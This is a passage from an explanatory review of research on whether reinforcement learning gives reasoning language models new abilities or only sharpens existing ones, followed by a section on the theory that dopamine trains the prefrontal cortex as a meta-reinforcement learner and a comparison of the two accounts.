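To rule out guessing, the researchers removed the AIME problems that the model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, then read the successful chains for the hardest remaining problems. The base model had solved seven of these and had a sound chain for five of the six they could judge. The trained model had solved six, four with a sound chain. The numbers are tiny, but luck doesn't seem to explain the base model's results. Guessing is nearly useless on programming problems, because programs have to pass tests, and the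 overlap between the problems each model solved was almost as complete. In one consecutive set of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved 19 of those plus four others.

Yue and colleagues also followed a single GRPO run on 2,000 olympiad problems:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
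| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They read the last column as a shrinking range of abilities. But the first 150 steps more than doubled accuracy on new problems and lowered pass@256 by only 0.8 points. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on new ones, while pass@256 fell by 4.4. The decline seems to come at least partly from training too often on the same small set of problems. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar decline after long GRPO training on a fixed set of GSM8K problems. A different objective kept pass@k above the base model's for much of that training, so the loss isn't inevitable.

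Less evidence supports the stronger claim that every reasoning path of the trained model already exists in the base model. Yue and colleagues showed that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's responses, but those responses came from only two problems.

A later check supports the same conclusion for easy problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* identifies 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 samples and was right 23.5% of the time with a single sample, so it could already solve these problems some of the time.

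### Random rewards and majority votes

Another argument for sharpening comes from rewards that contain no information about correctness. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so whatever produced the gain must already have been in the model.

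Random rewards should push each token up as often as down, so it is less obvious how they can change a model at all. One explanation involves GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can usefully move in one step. If the limit is 20%, a token with probability 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, but a token with probability 0.9 can never reach the upper limit because its probability would have to be 1.08. The limit therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, and the model drifts toward what it already tends to do, which for this model included reasoning in the style of computer code.

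Critics reply that this effect is too small to matter. Some suspect memorization instead. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which repeated the experiment, attributes much of the apparent gain to the model adapting to the prompt format. The untrained model already did about as well when prompted without that format.

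The gains from random rewards do not generalize well. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied true and random rewards to checkpoints from a model's pretraining. The earliest checkpoints barely improved with either. Later ones improved with true rewards, but random rewards still had little effect. Some random-reward runs reached high accuracy only at a still later stage. At the intermediate checkpoints, then, true rewards taught the model something that a nudge toward its existing habits did not.

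In training on majority votes, a model answers each problem several times and receives a reward for agreeing with its own most frequent answer. On a single problem, this can only reinforce an answer the model already prefers. But one such run raised majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, so the most frequent answer must have changed on some problems.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by considering a whole batch of problems together. All problems change the same weights, and each problem's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Wrong votes push the weights in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while correct ones add up. In five models, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within measurement error. Randomly reversing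 up to 30% of the true rewards also left the direction unchanged, but reversing the same share by a rule applied to every problem ruined it.

Training on true answers still gave better results than training on majority votes. But if the two kinds of reward move the weights in nearly the same direction, the success of majority votes is poor evidence that reinforcement only sharpens the model's use of procedures it already has. It shows that noisy labels can be good enough for training, but not what the model learns from accurate ones.

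### Sharpening without training

One can also sharpen a base model directly and see how much of the benefit of reinforcement appears. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du draw responses from

$$p_\alpha(y) \propto p(y)^\alpha, \qquad \alpha > 1,$$

where $p(y)$ is the base model's probability of a complete response. If three responses have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then $\alpha = 4$ changes these to 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. Calculating this exactly would require listing every possible response. Their program instead rewrites part of a response again and again, favoring versions to which the base model assigns a higher probability. They report accuracy on par with a model trained by reinforcement, and sometimes better. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster. Its pass@k keeps rising with more samples, where the trained models stop gaining.

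The match does not extend to harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on three base models and their trained counterparts. It recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement on MATH-500 and brought no consistent gain on AIME. The sampler may account for some of this shortfall. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) argues that existing samplers do not sample from their target distribution. A perfect sampler might do better, but so far this kind of sharpening has not reproduced the effect of reinforcement on hard problems.

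The same researchers found that the effect of reinforcement training is concentrated in surprisingly few tokens. They had Qwen3-4B-Base answer 120 AIME problems, but replaced its top next token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. This affected about 4% of tokens. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%, and the average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217.

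Part of the gain comes from how the answer opens. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, raised accuracy to 13.2% with no other help. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered accuracy to 4.5%, so the placement of such words seems to matter far more than their number. Most of the inserted tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

At 256 samples, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4% and the hybrid 67.5%. The hybrid's lead over the base model could be due to chance. Its lead over the trained model is more reliable, and suggests that a model can make the useful choices learned in training without the usual loss of variety. The experiment resembles the example with five decisions, in that a few better choices, each within the base model's range, redirect the whole solution.

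### Longer training and less familiar tasks

The main evidence for discovery came from ProRL, an Nvidia project that trained a small reasoning model for unusually long on a wide range of tasks. Its researchers reported that the model learned to solve problems its starting model could not. Wu, Xuan and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, later compared the two models problem by problem, with up to 16,384 samples on some tasks.

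The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 problems that the starting model never solved, but it no longer solved 175 that the starting model did. Only nine of the 48 gains were in mathematics. On one hard graph-coloring task, the first version was right 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzles, including another form of graph coloring, the first version stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested, which makes them the best candidates in the comparison for the discovery of new procedures.

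Some of the losses may overstate the decline in reasoning ability. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 samples and the trained model solved 83.3%. With that many samples, random guessing would find the correct answer to nearly every problem, so a model whose wrong answers are more varied has an advantage unrelated to reasoning.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that reinforcement first narrows the range of problems a model can solve and later, if training continues, widens it. In a separate run by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, the range kept narrowing. After 30 steps, the model had gained 13 olympiad problems and lost 22. After 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61, but 300 steps may be too few to reach the second phase.

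Clearer gains come from tasks that pretraining has covered less. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled what pretraining covered by pretraining small models on synthetic word problems requiring 2 to 10 operations. They accepted an answer only if every step was correct, which rules out lucky guesses. On problems in this range, reinforcement training raised pass@1 but never pass@128. When reinforcement training used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only sometimes, pass@128 also rose on problems longer than any in pretraining. Much easier or much harder training problems did not have this effect.

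A November 2026 result on a practical task is even more one-sided. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that writes formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program should do. Of 300 problems, reinforcement training added 33 that the fine-tuned starting model failed to solve in 256 samples, and lost one. The trained model solved more problems with 8 samples than the starting model did with 256. By the usual test this is discovery, although, as the table above shows, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand samples would often fail to solve it in 256.

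Frontier models have proved open conjectures, including the Unique Games Conjecture. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz described the construction in that proof as completely new. Such results do not show what reinforcement training contributed, because they also depended on pretraining and the computation used on each problem.

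### Short budgets and chained skills

Setlur and Kumar also use their argument about token budgets and narrow problem sets to try to reconcile the two sides, which they say have mostly studied different conditions. Short budgets and narrow data lead to sharpening, in which each success makes the same response more likely and the model's answers become shorter and less varied. Discovery comes from chaining attempts and checks in a longer response. The base model has the skill needed for each step but would very rarely write the whole chain.

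The evidence for their account's predictions is uneven. Sharpening should help less on hard competitions. The failure of random rewards on AIME 2025 fits that prediction, but the model's suspected memorization of the older benchmark could also explain it. Chaining should depend on the verification-generation gap and let a model use more tokens than it had in training. The Countdown and multiplication experiments in *e3* support both predictions about chaining, but only in small models.

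The most important prediction here, that chaining solves problems beyond the base model's reach, has the weakest support. In *e3*, pass@32 hardly moved. Yue and colleagues tested a programming model with a budget of 32,000 tokens and found that the starting model caught up, as usual. ProRL combined long training with varied tasks and still lost more problems than it gained. However, both of those models started from one that had learned long reasoning by imitation, so reinforcement may have sharpened chaining that was already there. Testing the explanation requires varying the budget and the range of problems separately, which none of these experiments did.

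Setlur and Kumar also point to their own earlier work on rewards for intermediate steps. Outcome reward rarely helped a model solve problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 samples, while rewards for intermediate steps helped it solve many of them. If that holds more widely, the limit may come from outcome reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### How rare is too rare

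A model can't earn a reward for an answer it never samples, so training needs some way to reach such answers. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model before each of three rounds of reinforcement, using worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what it could solve. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points from the starting models' level, while ordinary reinforcement lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the worked solutions came from a teacher, the gain is evidence for combining fine-tuning with reinforcement, but little evidence of what reinforcement can find alone.

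Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how rare a behavior can be before reinforcement learning fails to strengthen it. Their puzzles closely resemble the lever game. A key usually opens a chest, but in some games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. One failure with the key could be bad luck, but after two or three, switching to the hammer is usually better. They trained small models from scratch, so they could control how often the training games included a timely switch.

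When the switch made up 1 in 23 of the relevant decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made the switch even rarer. But with four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it at 1 in 232.

The best predictor of whether a run learned the switch was the number of groups expected to contain at least one successful switch, and about 35 such groups gave it an even chance. If one attempt in a thousand switches successfully and each group has eight attempts, about 0.8% of groups contain a success, so reaching 35 would take about 4,400 groups, or 35,000 attempts. The figure of 35 comes from these puzzles and from small models, the largest with 85 million weights. The models also saw each failure directly, unlike a model checking its own arithmetic.

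In nearly all the runs, the model learned to switch to the alternative tool for all nine obstacles or for none. In one run, it never tried that tool on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. This happened because training had strengthened a general habit of switching after failure, which the model already had in a weak form. If we looked at that obstacle alone, we would conclude that the model had discovered a solution it had never tried.

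## Dopamine as the trainer of a prefrontal learner

In the key-and-chest puzzles, reward turned a weak habit of switching after failure into a general one. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and their colleagues at the AI company DeepMind propose that brains acquire fast learning in a similar way. In their theory, dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex over many tasks until it can adapt within each new task on its own. The prefrontal cortex is the front part of the brain's outer layer and is important for planning and holding information in mind. The theory keeps an older account of dopamine but gives dopamine a different role.

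### The reward prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others. The standard account of its role in learning goes back to recordings from macaques by Schultz, Dayan and Montague, reviewed in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026). Between 55% and 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward. They fired less when an expected reward did not come, and their firing did not change when a fully expected reward arrived.

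This pattern matches a quantity from reinforcement learning called the reward prediction error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$, $V(s)$ is the total future reward the animal expects in situation $s$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Suppose there is no discounting and a light always comes just before juice worth 1. At first the animal expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of +1. Once the animal has learned the connection, the light raises its expectation from 0 to 1, so the error of +1 now occurs at the light. The juice then produces no error, but if it fails to come, the error is −1.

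On the standard account, brief bursts and dips in dopamine (phasic dopamine) carry this error to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. Bursts strengthen the synapses, or connections between neurons, that contributed to a recent action, which makes the animal more likely to repeat it. *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity* (Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020) describes a mechanism that could support this learning, in which dopamine enlarges the tiny spines through which striatal neurons receive signals, but only within a few seconds of activity on both sides of the synapse.

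Optogenetic experiments, which use light to control genetically modified neurons, also support the account. Animals normally learn little about a new cue if an older cue already predicts the reward, because the reward causes no prediction error. Steinberg and colleagues found that rats did learn about the new cue if the researchers stimulated their dopamine neurons.

Dudhabhate and Costa note that some dopamine neurons don't signal anything like a prediction error, and that dopamine can rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) offers an alternative to the prediction-error account, in which animals look back for causes whenever a reward arrives. This alternative explains why mice in the paper's experiments learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart.

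### Two learners in one brain

Other findings raised the harder question of why the brain should need dopamine to learn from reward if the prefrontal cortex seems able to do it alone. In an experiment by Tsutsui and colleagues, monkeys chose between two visual targets whose chances of giving juice changed from time to time. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex encoded the monkey's last choice, whether it had been rewarded, the updated value of each target and the upcoming choice. These are the quantities a reinforcement learning algorithm needs.

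One proposal was that dopamine handles model-free learning, which strengthens actions that were followed by reward, while the prefrontal cortex handles model-based learning, which uses knowledge of how the task works. But dopamine signals also reflect such knowledge. In an experiment by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, monkeys had to look at a target that appeared on the left or right of a screen. Only one side gave juice at any time, and the sides occasionally swapped. After a monkey discovered the swap on one side, its dopamine response to the other side changed too, before it had seen any new outcome there.

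Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, also found that dopamine neurons in rats responded to the inferred value of cues that had never come with a reward. *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* (2018) reports that mice trained on two reward sizes interpreted sizes in between as belonging to one or the other. A mouse can be disappointed by slightly less than the large reward and pleasantly surprised by slightly more than the small one, so the dopamine responses did not simply rise with the amount of water.

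### Three premises

Wang and Kurth-Nelson's theory starts from three premises, each of which other researchers had already proposed:

- The prefrontal cortex, together with the parts of the striatum and thalamus connected to it, forms a recurrent network. The network receives information about what the animal perceives, what it just did and what reward followed.
- Dopamine carries a reward prediction error, which adjusts the synapses of this network by model-free reinforcement learning.
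- The animal faces a series of related tasks, not a single task.

If all three hold, they argue, the network's changing activity will come to implement a second learning algorithm. Dopamine drives the outer loop by changing synapses over many tasks. The inner loop is prefrontal activity, which carries information from one trial to the next and can change behavior without changing the synapses.

The computer model is a version of the lever-playing network from *Learning to reinforcement learn*. At every step, it receives its last action and reward. In most simulations it has 48 units, with gates that control what each unit stores, keeps and passes on. The network chooses an action and estimates future reward, and that estimate is the $V$ in the prediction error that trains it. As in the lever experiments, the researchers freeze the weights before testing the network on new tasks.

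The network reproduced the monkeys' behavior in the task used by Tsutsui and colleagues. In that task, a target becomes more likely to pay the longer the monkey ignores it. If its basic chance is $p_0$ and the monkey has passed it over $n$ times, the chance of a reward is

$$p = 1 - (1-p_0)^{n+1}.$$

A target with a 10% base chance of reward reaches 47% after the monkey has ignored it for five trials, which is better than the 40% chance at a richer target the monkey has just chosen. The monkey therefore gets more reward by choosing both targets, in proportion to the rewards they yield. After about 15,000 training episodes, the network did this with its weights frozen, even for reward settings left out of training. Its units encoded the last action, the last reward and the current values, as the monkeys' neurons did.

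### A learning rate that adjusts itself

The algorithm that emerges in the network can differ from the one that trained it. A simple way to learn the value of a lever is to update an estimate after each outcome:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how much one outcome changes an estimate. If a player expects a lever to pay 75% of the time and it fails once, a rate of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 67.5%, while a rate of 0.5 lowers it to 37.5%. The low rate is better if the lever's odds never change, since one failure is probably bad luck, but a higher rate is better if they change often. Behrens and colleagues found that people adjust their learning rate in this way, and that activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracks how volatile the task is.

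Wang and Kurth-Nelson tested their frozen network on the same kind of task. In one version, the better lever stayed the same for 100 trials and then changed every 25. Although its weights could not change, the network adjusted its learning, and like people, it learned faster in the volatile period. About 37% of its units tracked the volatility. The learning rates that described its choices were orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used to train its weights, but the exact ratio means little because one rate applies to expected reward and the other to weights.

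This flexibility came from the training tasks, which also alternated between stable and volatile periods. The researchers assume that people come to the laboratory with similar experience. That seems plausible, but the simulation can't test it.

### From inferred value to model-based choice

The theory can explain the dopamine responses that Bromberg-Martin and colleagues recorded. The prediction error depends on the value estimate from the prefrontal network, which has learned that when one side stops giving rewards, the other starts. When the network detects a swap, its estimates for both sides change, and so do the prediction errors. The simulated errors showed this pattern, but they responded as strongly to inferred changes as to experienced ones. The monkeys' dopamine neurons responded less to inferred changes.

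A harder case is the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues designed to distinguish model-free from model-based learning. In the version that Wang and Kurth-Nelson used, the player chooses left or right. Left leads to state A 80% of the time and to state B otherwise, and right has the reverse odds. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these two probabilities have a 2.5% chance of swapping before each trial.

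Suppose a player who doesn't know which state is better chooses left, ends up in B by the uncommon route, and gets a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose left again, because left led to a reward. A model-based learner concludes that B is the better state with 90% probability. Ignoring the small chance of a swap, right now offers about a 69% chance of reward and left only 31%, so it switches. The two kinds of learner differ only after an uncommon transition:

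| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeats | Repeats |
| Uncommon transition, reward | Repeats | Switches |
| Common transition, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Uncommon transition, no reward | Switches | Repeats |

Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained the network on 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each, using only model-free reinforcement learning. With its weights frozen, it behaved like the model-based learner. A model-based algorithm's prediction errors explained 89% of the variance in the network's prediction errors, while the part unique to the model-free algorithm's errors explained almost none. A model-free trainer can therefore produce a model-based learner, which would explain why dopamine signals reflect knowledge of the task. The network's behavior was more purely model-based than that of people in the original study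 by Daw and colleagues.

Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) point out in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* that an animal could show model-based behavior in this task without planning, by inferring which state currently leads to reward and applying a fixed habit such as "go right when B is good". Wang and Kurth-Nelson had also tried a task that requires more foresight, with 32 connected states and rewards in new places every time. The network did better than a strategy of taking the shortest path to the largest reward. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) compared a meta-RL network with brain recordings from people working through a chain of objects step by step, and reports that the network reproduced the pattern of their brain activity.

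### Harlow's monkeys

The idea of learning to learn is much older than these networks. In 1949, the psychologist Harry Harlow described an experiment in which monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always covered food. The objects changed places at random, and after six trials Harlow replaced them with a new pair. At first, the monkeys needed several trials to learn which object to choose. After a few hundred pairs, they needed only one. Like the two-lever player, they had to guess on the first trial, but then they stayed with that object if it had covered food and switched to the other if it had not.

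Wang and Kurth-Nelson adapted this into a task in which a network had to turn its view toward one of two photographs on a simulated screen. They used a larger network with an added image-processing system. When tested on new photographs with its weights frozen, a successful network chose at chance on the first trial and almost perfectly from the second trial on. It did equally well when the researchers trained it on a version in which the unrewarded picture changed on every trial.

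But only 14 of the 50 networks reached this level, and the published learning curves include only those 14. Training took about 100,000 episodes on each of 32 parallel copies of the task, while Harlow's data cover 312 pairs of objects. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the networks also had to learn to see and to keep their view on the screen, whereas a monkey already knows how to look at things. Still, although the simulation shows that reward can produce one-trial learning, it doesn't show that reward does so reliably or as quickly as in monkeys.

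### Can dopamine also carry news of a reward?

Artificial changes in dopamine can affect an animal's choices within a session, which is puzzling if dopamine changes behavior only slowly. Stopper and colleagues gave rats a choice between a lever with a small, certain reward and one with a large, uncertain reward. Suppressing dopamine when the large reward arrived made the rats choose the risky lever less often, while triggering dopamine when that lever gave no reward made them choose it more often. On the standard account, the manipulation changed the rats' synapses.

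Wang and Kurth-Nelson suggest that dopamine may have a second role, as one of the signals that carry information about recent rewards to the prefrontal network. They built a version of the model whose action-selecting part received the prediction error as an input instead of the reward. They then altered that input while keeping the weights frozen. If the risky lever yields a reward of 4 when the network predicted 2, the error is +2. Subtracting 4 changes the error to −2, which signals a smaller reward than predicted. The network's preferences shifted in the same directions as the rats'.

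This removes an apparent counterexample to the theory, but the rats' choices don't favor either explanation because both predict the same behavior. A drug study in people, *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* (2025), also supports a fast and a slow role for dopamine. People who produced more dopamine relied more on working memory, and methylphenidate sped up their slower learning from reward. But dopamine might help working memory by keeping its contents stable, without carrying information about rewards.

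### Predictions

All the evidence in the 2018 paper comes from simulations of experiments that others had already done, and the researchers aimed only to reproduce broad patterns, so new experiments are a better test. Wang and Kurth-Nelson predicted that disrupting phasic dopamine while an animal is first learning a task would prevent model-based behavior from developing. They also predicted that damaging or silencing the prefrontal cortex, or the parts of the striatum connected to it, would remove the model-based component from dopamine signals. Finally, they suggested comparing activity in the model with recordings from animals.

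The two-loop account also predicts that blocking synaptic change in the prefrontal network should interfere with learning a task, but that an animal that has already learned it should still adjust its choices from trial to trial.

### Blocking synaptic change in mice

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues tested that prediction directly in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023). Mice licked one of two spouts for water. On each trial, one spout was more likely to receive a new drop (for example, 60% against 10%), and the better side changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over many sessions, the mice learned to follow recent rewards.

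The researchers then blocked one form of synaptic strengthening in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes. They used a protein that, under blue light, inhibits CaMKII, an enzyme needed for this strengthening. Five mice received this treatment after every choice for 30 sessions, and five control mice received the light but lacked the protein. The groups performed about equally for the first five days. After that, the treated mice fell behind and made less use of recent rewards.

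In five other mice, the researchers blocked the strengthening on every second session once the animals were experts. The mice's choices did not detectably change. But when the researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex itself on some trials, expert mice largely stopped using their reward history on those trials and fell back on a preference for one side. The mice mostly recovered on the following trials. In this task, then, they needed synaptic change to learn the strategy and ongoing activity in the orbitofrontal cortex to use it.

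This is the strongest support the theory has received, though it comes from small groups of mice. The treatment delayed learning without preventing it, so other synapses or brain areas must contribute. Hattori and colleagues acknowledge that synaptic changes that don't need CaMKII could still help expert mice adapt between trials. Their own networks used units without memory gates and kept their weights fixed throughout each session of 500 trials, yet learned to follow recent rewards. The theory therefore doesn't depend on the gated units of the 2018 model.

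Fast learning might still come from fast changes in synapses. *Striatal endocannabinoids drive one-shot learning* (Piette, Hubert and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single brief contact with sticky tape could strengthen connections from the cortex to the striatum and make mice avoid the tape a day or more later. Disrupting the mechanism impaired this learning. However, the task involved no reward, and forming a lasting memory is different from adjusting to each outcome.

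### What changes in the prefrontal cortex

If training reshapes the inner loop, prefrontal activity should respond differently to the same reward before and after an animal learns how a task works. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in four rats. The rats searched for food in a maze with three patches, each with two feeding ports. After the rats had learned this basic task, the researchers added a rule: each return to a port without leaving the patch made food there less likely, and moving to another patch restored the chance of food.

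Over about a week, the rats learned to leave the best patch for a short visit elsewhere and then come back, even if they had found food on the short visit. The researchers recorded 70 to 500 neurons at a time in the medial prefrontal cortex and used them to estimate how inclined each rat was to leave its patch. On the first day with the new rule, this estimate fell after a reward, as expected if a reward simply makes a patch seem better. By days five to seven, the estimate rose when a rat was rewarded on entering a patch, as if the rat expected the food there to run out. In three of the four rats, it also fell more sharply when the rat returned to a patch, before the rat knew whether there was food.

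This is what a change in a prefrontal learning algorithm might look like. But Sun and colleagues did not examine synapses or dopamine, so their results can't show what produced the change.

### Rewards that guide choices without dopamine

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' own experiment, which used a version of the two-step task for mice, poses a bigger problem for the idea that dopamine is involved at every stage. Mice chose between a left and a right port, each of which usually led to one of two further ports, up or down. When one of these had an 80% chance of giving water, the other had a 20% chance, and the probabilities switched from time to time. After a reward at the up port, the dopamine response to the down port was smaller on the next trial. As in the monkeys, dopamine reflected an inference about an option the animal had not just tried.

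The researchers then used light to activate dopamine neurons on a quarter of trials in seven trained mice. Activating them just after a mouse chose left or right made it more likely to repeat that choice. Activating them when the mouse learned whether it would get water had no significant effect on its next choice, although this was when dopamine normally changed most. The Bayes factor was 0.048, meaning the data were about 21 times more probable if the stimulation had no effect than if it acted like a reward. Suppressing dopamine neurons at the same moment in seven other mice also had no effect, with a Bayes factor of 0.062. Separate tests confirmed that the light was strong enough to change behavior in both groups.

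Real rewards strongly influenced the next choice, so the mice must have learned about them in another way. This supports the central claim of the 2018 theory, that fast learning does not depend on dopamine changing synapses after each outcome. It also counts against the suggestion that dopamine itself carries information about rewards to the prefrontal network, at least in this task. The result is compatible with the original model, in which the network could learn of a reward from its taste or a sound.

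The results of Stopper and colleagues may still be compatible with those from the two-step task. In their task, the outcome came directly after the choice of lever, so dopamine at that point could reinforce the choice. In the two-step task, the last action before the outcome is a poke at the up or down port, and reinforcing that poke doesn't help the mouse choose between left and right.

### Does dopamine train the prefrontal cortex at all?

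Blanco-Pozo and colleagues also propose a different trainer. In their model, a recurrent network representing the prefrontal cortex learns to predict what the animal will observe next. A second network, representing the striatum and related areas, uses dopamine's prediction errors to learn which actions suit each state the first network infers. When tested with both networks frozen, the model made choices like those of the mice and reproduced the inferred values. The researchers also simulated bursts of dopamine as changes in the second network's weights. A burst after the first choice made the model repeat that choice, but a burst at the outcome had no effect on the next choice.

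The model keeps the two loops, since slow changes in synapses still produce fast learning through activity. But in this model dopamine doesn't train the prefrontal cortex, which could learn the structure of a task without reward. Hattori and colleagues' results fit the two-loop account with or without dopamine as the training signal, because blocking CaMKII would interfere with synaptic change whatever signal drives it.

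Telling the two apart would require disrupting dopamine while animals are still learning how the task works, as in the first prediction made in 2018. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues changed dopamine only in mice that had already had weeks of training. Liebana, Laffere and colleagues came closer to this test in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025). They measured and manipulated dopamine in the striatum as mice went from beginners to experts on a decision task, and found that each mouse's early strategy determined the one it used weeks later. Their results support a role for dopamine in slow learning, but the mice learned only one task, so the experiment did not test whether dopamine helps animals learn how to learn across many.

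## Reasoning models and the prefrontal learner compared

The prefrontal theory and the meta-learning reading of reasoning models both come from the lever experiments of 2016. Wang and Kurth-Nelson adapted their simulated prefrontal network from one of them. Qu and colleagues drew on RL² to describe a chain of thought as a learning algorithm that uses its earlier episodes as training data. The two accounts were bound to resemble each other, so their resemblance is no evidence that reasoning models work like brains.

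Few researchers have directly compared reasoning models with the prefrontal learner. Xiang and colleagues draw on psychology's distinction between quick, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, not on dopamine. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) cites three studies that used the RL² framework to model brain areas, but does not assign the outer loop to any brain region in its own experiments. The most explicit published comparison is *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026), which names two groups of units in language models "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons". Its analogy concerns signals inside a model, and it does not compare the two loops. Most of the comparison between the loops is therefore inferred from separate literatures.

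| Part | Prefrontal learner | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Outer signal | A prediction error at each moment | One score per answer, compared within a group |
| What changes | Synapses in the prefrontal network | The model's weights |
| Inner state | Recurrent activity | Written text, and attention over it |
| Starting point | An untrained network, in the simulations | A model pretrained on human writing |
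| Tasks | Many variants of one task | Many problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects |
| Reward within a task | An input on every trial | None, unless a tool or test gives feedback |

Synapses and weights are the closest match. But a developer can freeze a model's weights, while an animal's synapses keep changing, so the two loops are less cleanly separated in a brain.

### One signal per moment or one per answer

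GRPO also compares reward with an expectation. If two of eight sampled answers to 17 × 24 are correct, the group's mean reward is 0.25, which estimates the model's chance of success before it writes the first token. A correct answer's reward of 1 exceeds that mean by 0.75, and GRPO then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation.

A dopamine-like signal would distribute the same 0.75 along the answer. Suppose the chance of success falls from 0.25 to 0.10 when the model writes that 17 × 4 is 58, rises to 0.95 when it corrects this to 68, and reaches 1 at the end. The prediction errors are −0.15, +0.85 and +0.05. Like progress rewards along a single chain, they add up to the difference between the end and the start, provided there is no discounting and no earlier reward:

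$$\sum_t \delta_t = r - V(s_0).$$

GRPO gives the full 0.75 to every token, including the false 58. With accurate value estimates, a separate signal for each moment pushes the weights in the same direction on average as GRPO's shared signal, but with less noise. The choice of signal therefore affects how many samples training needs more than what the model can eventually learn.

Some ways of training reasoning models come closer to the dopamine account. Proximal Policy Optimization predicts the reward at each token. A progress reward scores each episode, although it measures the chance of success if the model had to answer at once. Unlike the simulated prefrontal network, a model trained with GRPO is not trained to estimate future reward, so any running estimate of success in the model must be a by-product of pretraining or of learning to answer.

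### Activity, text and a head start

The simulated network has to hold all its information about the current task in a small set of units, which it updates at every step. A reasoning model keeps every token it has written. Through attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one, it can retrieve "17 × 20 = 340" thousands of tokens later, but a false 398 also stays available.

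The model's state also includes more than the visible text. Each token produces internal activity that the model can use when it processes later tokens. The text and the weights fully determine this activity, but it can contain information that isn't stated in the text, such as whether an answer looks wrong.

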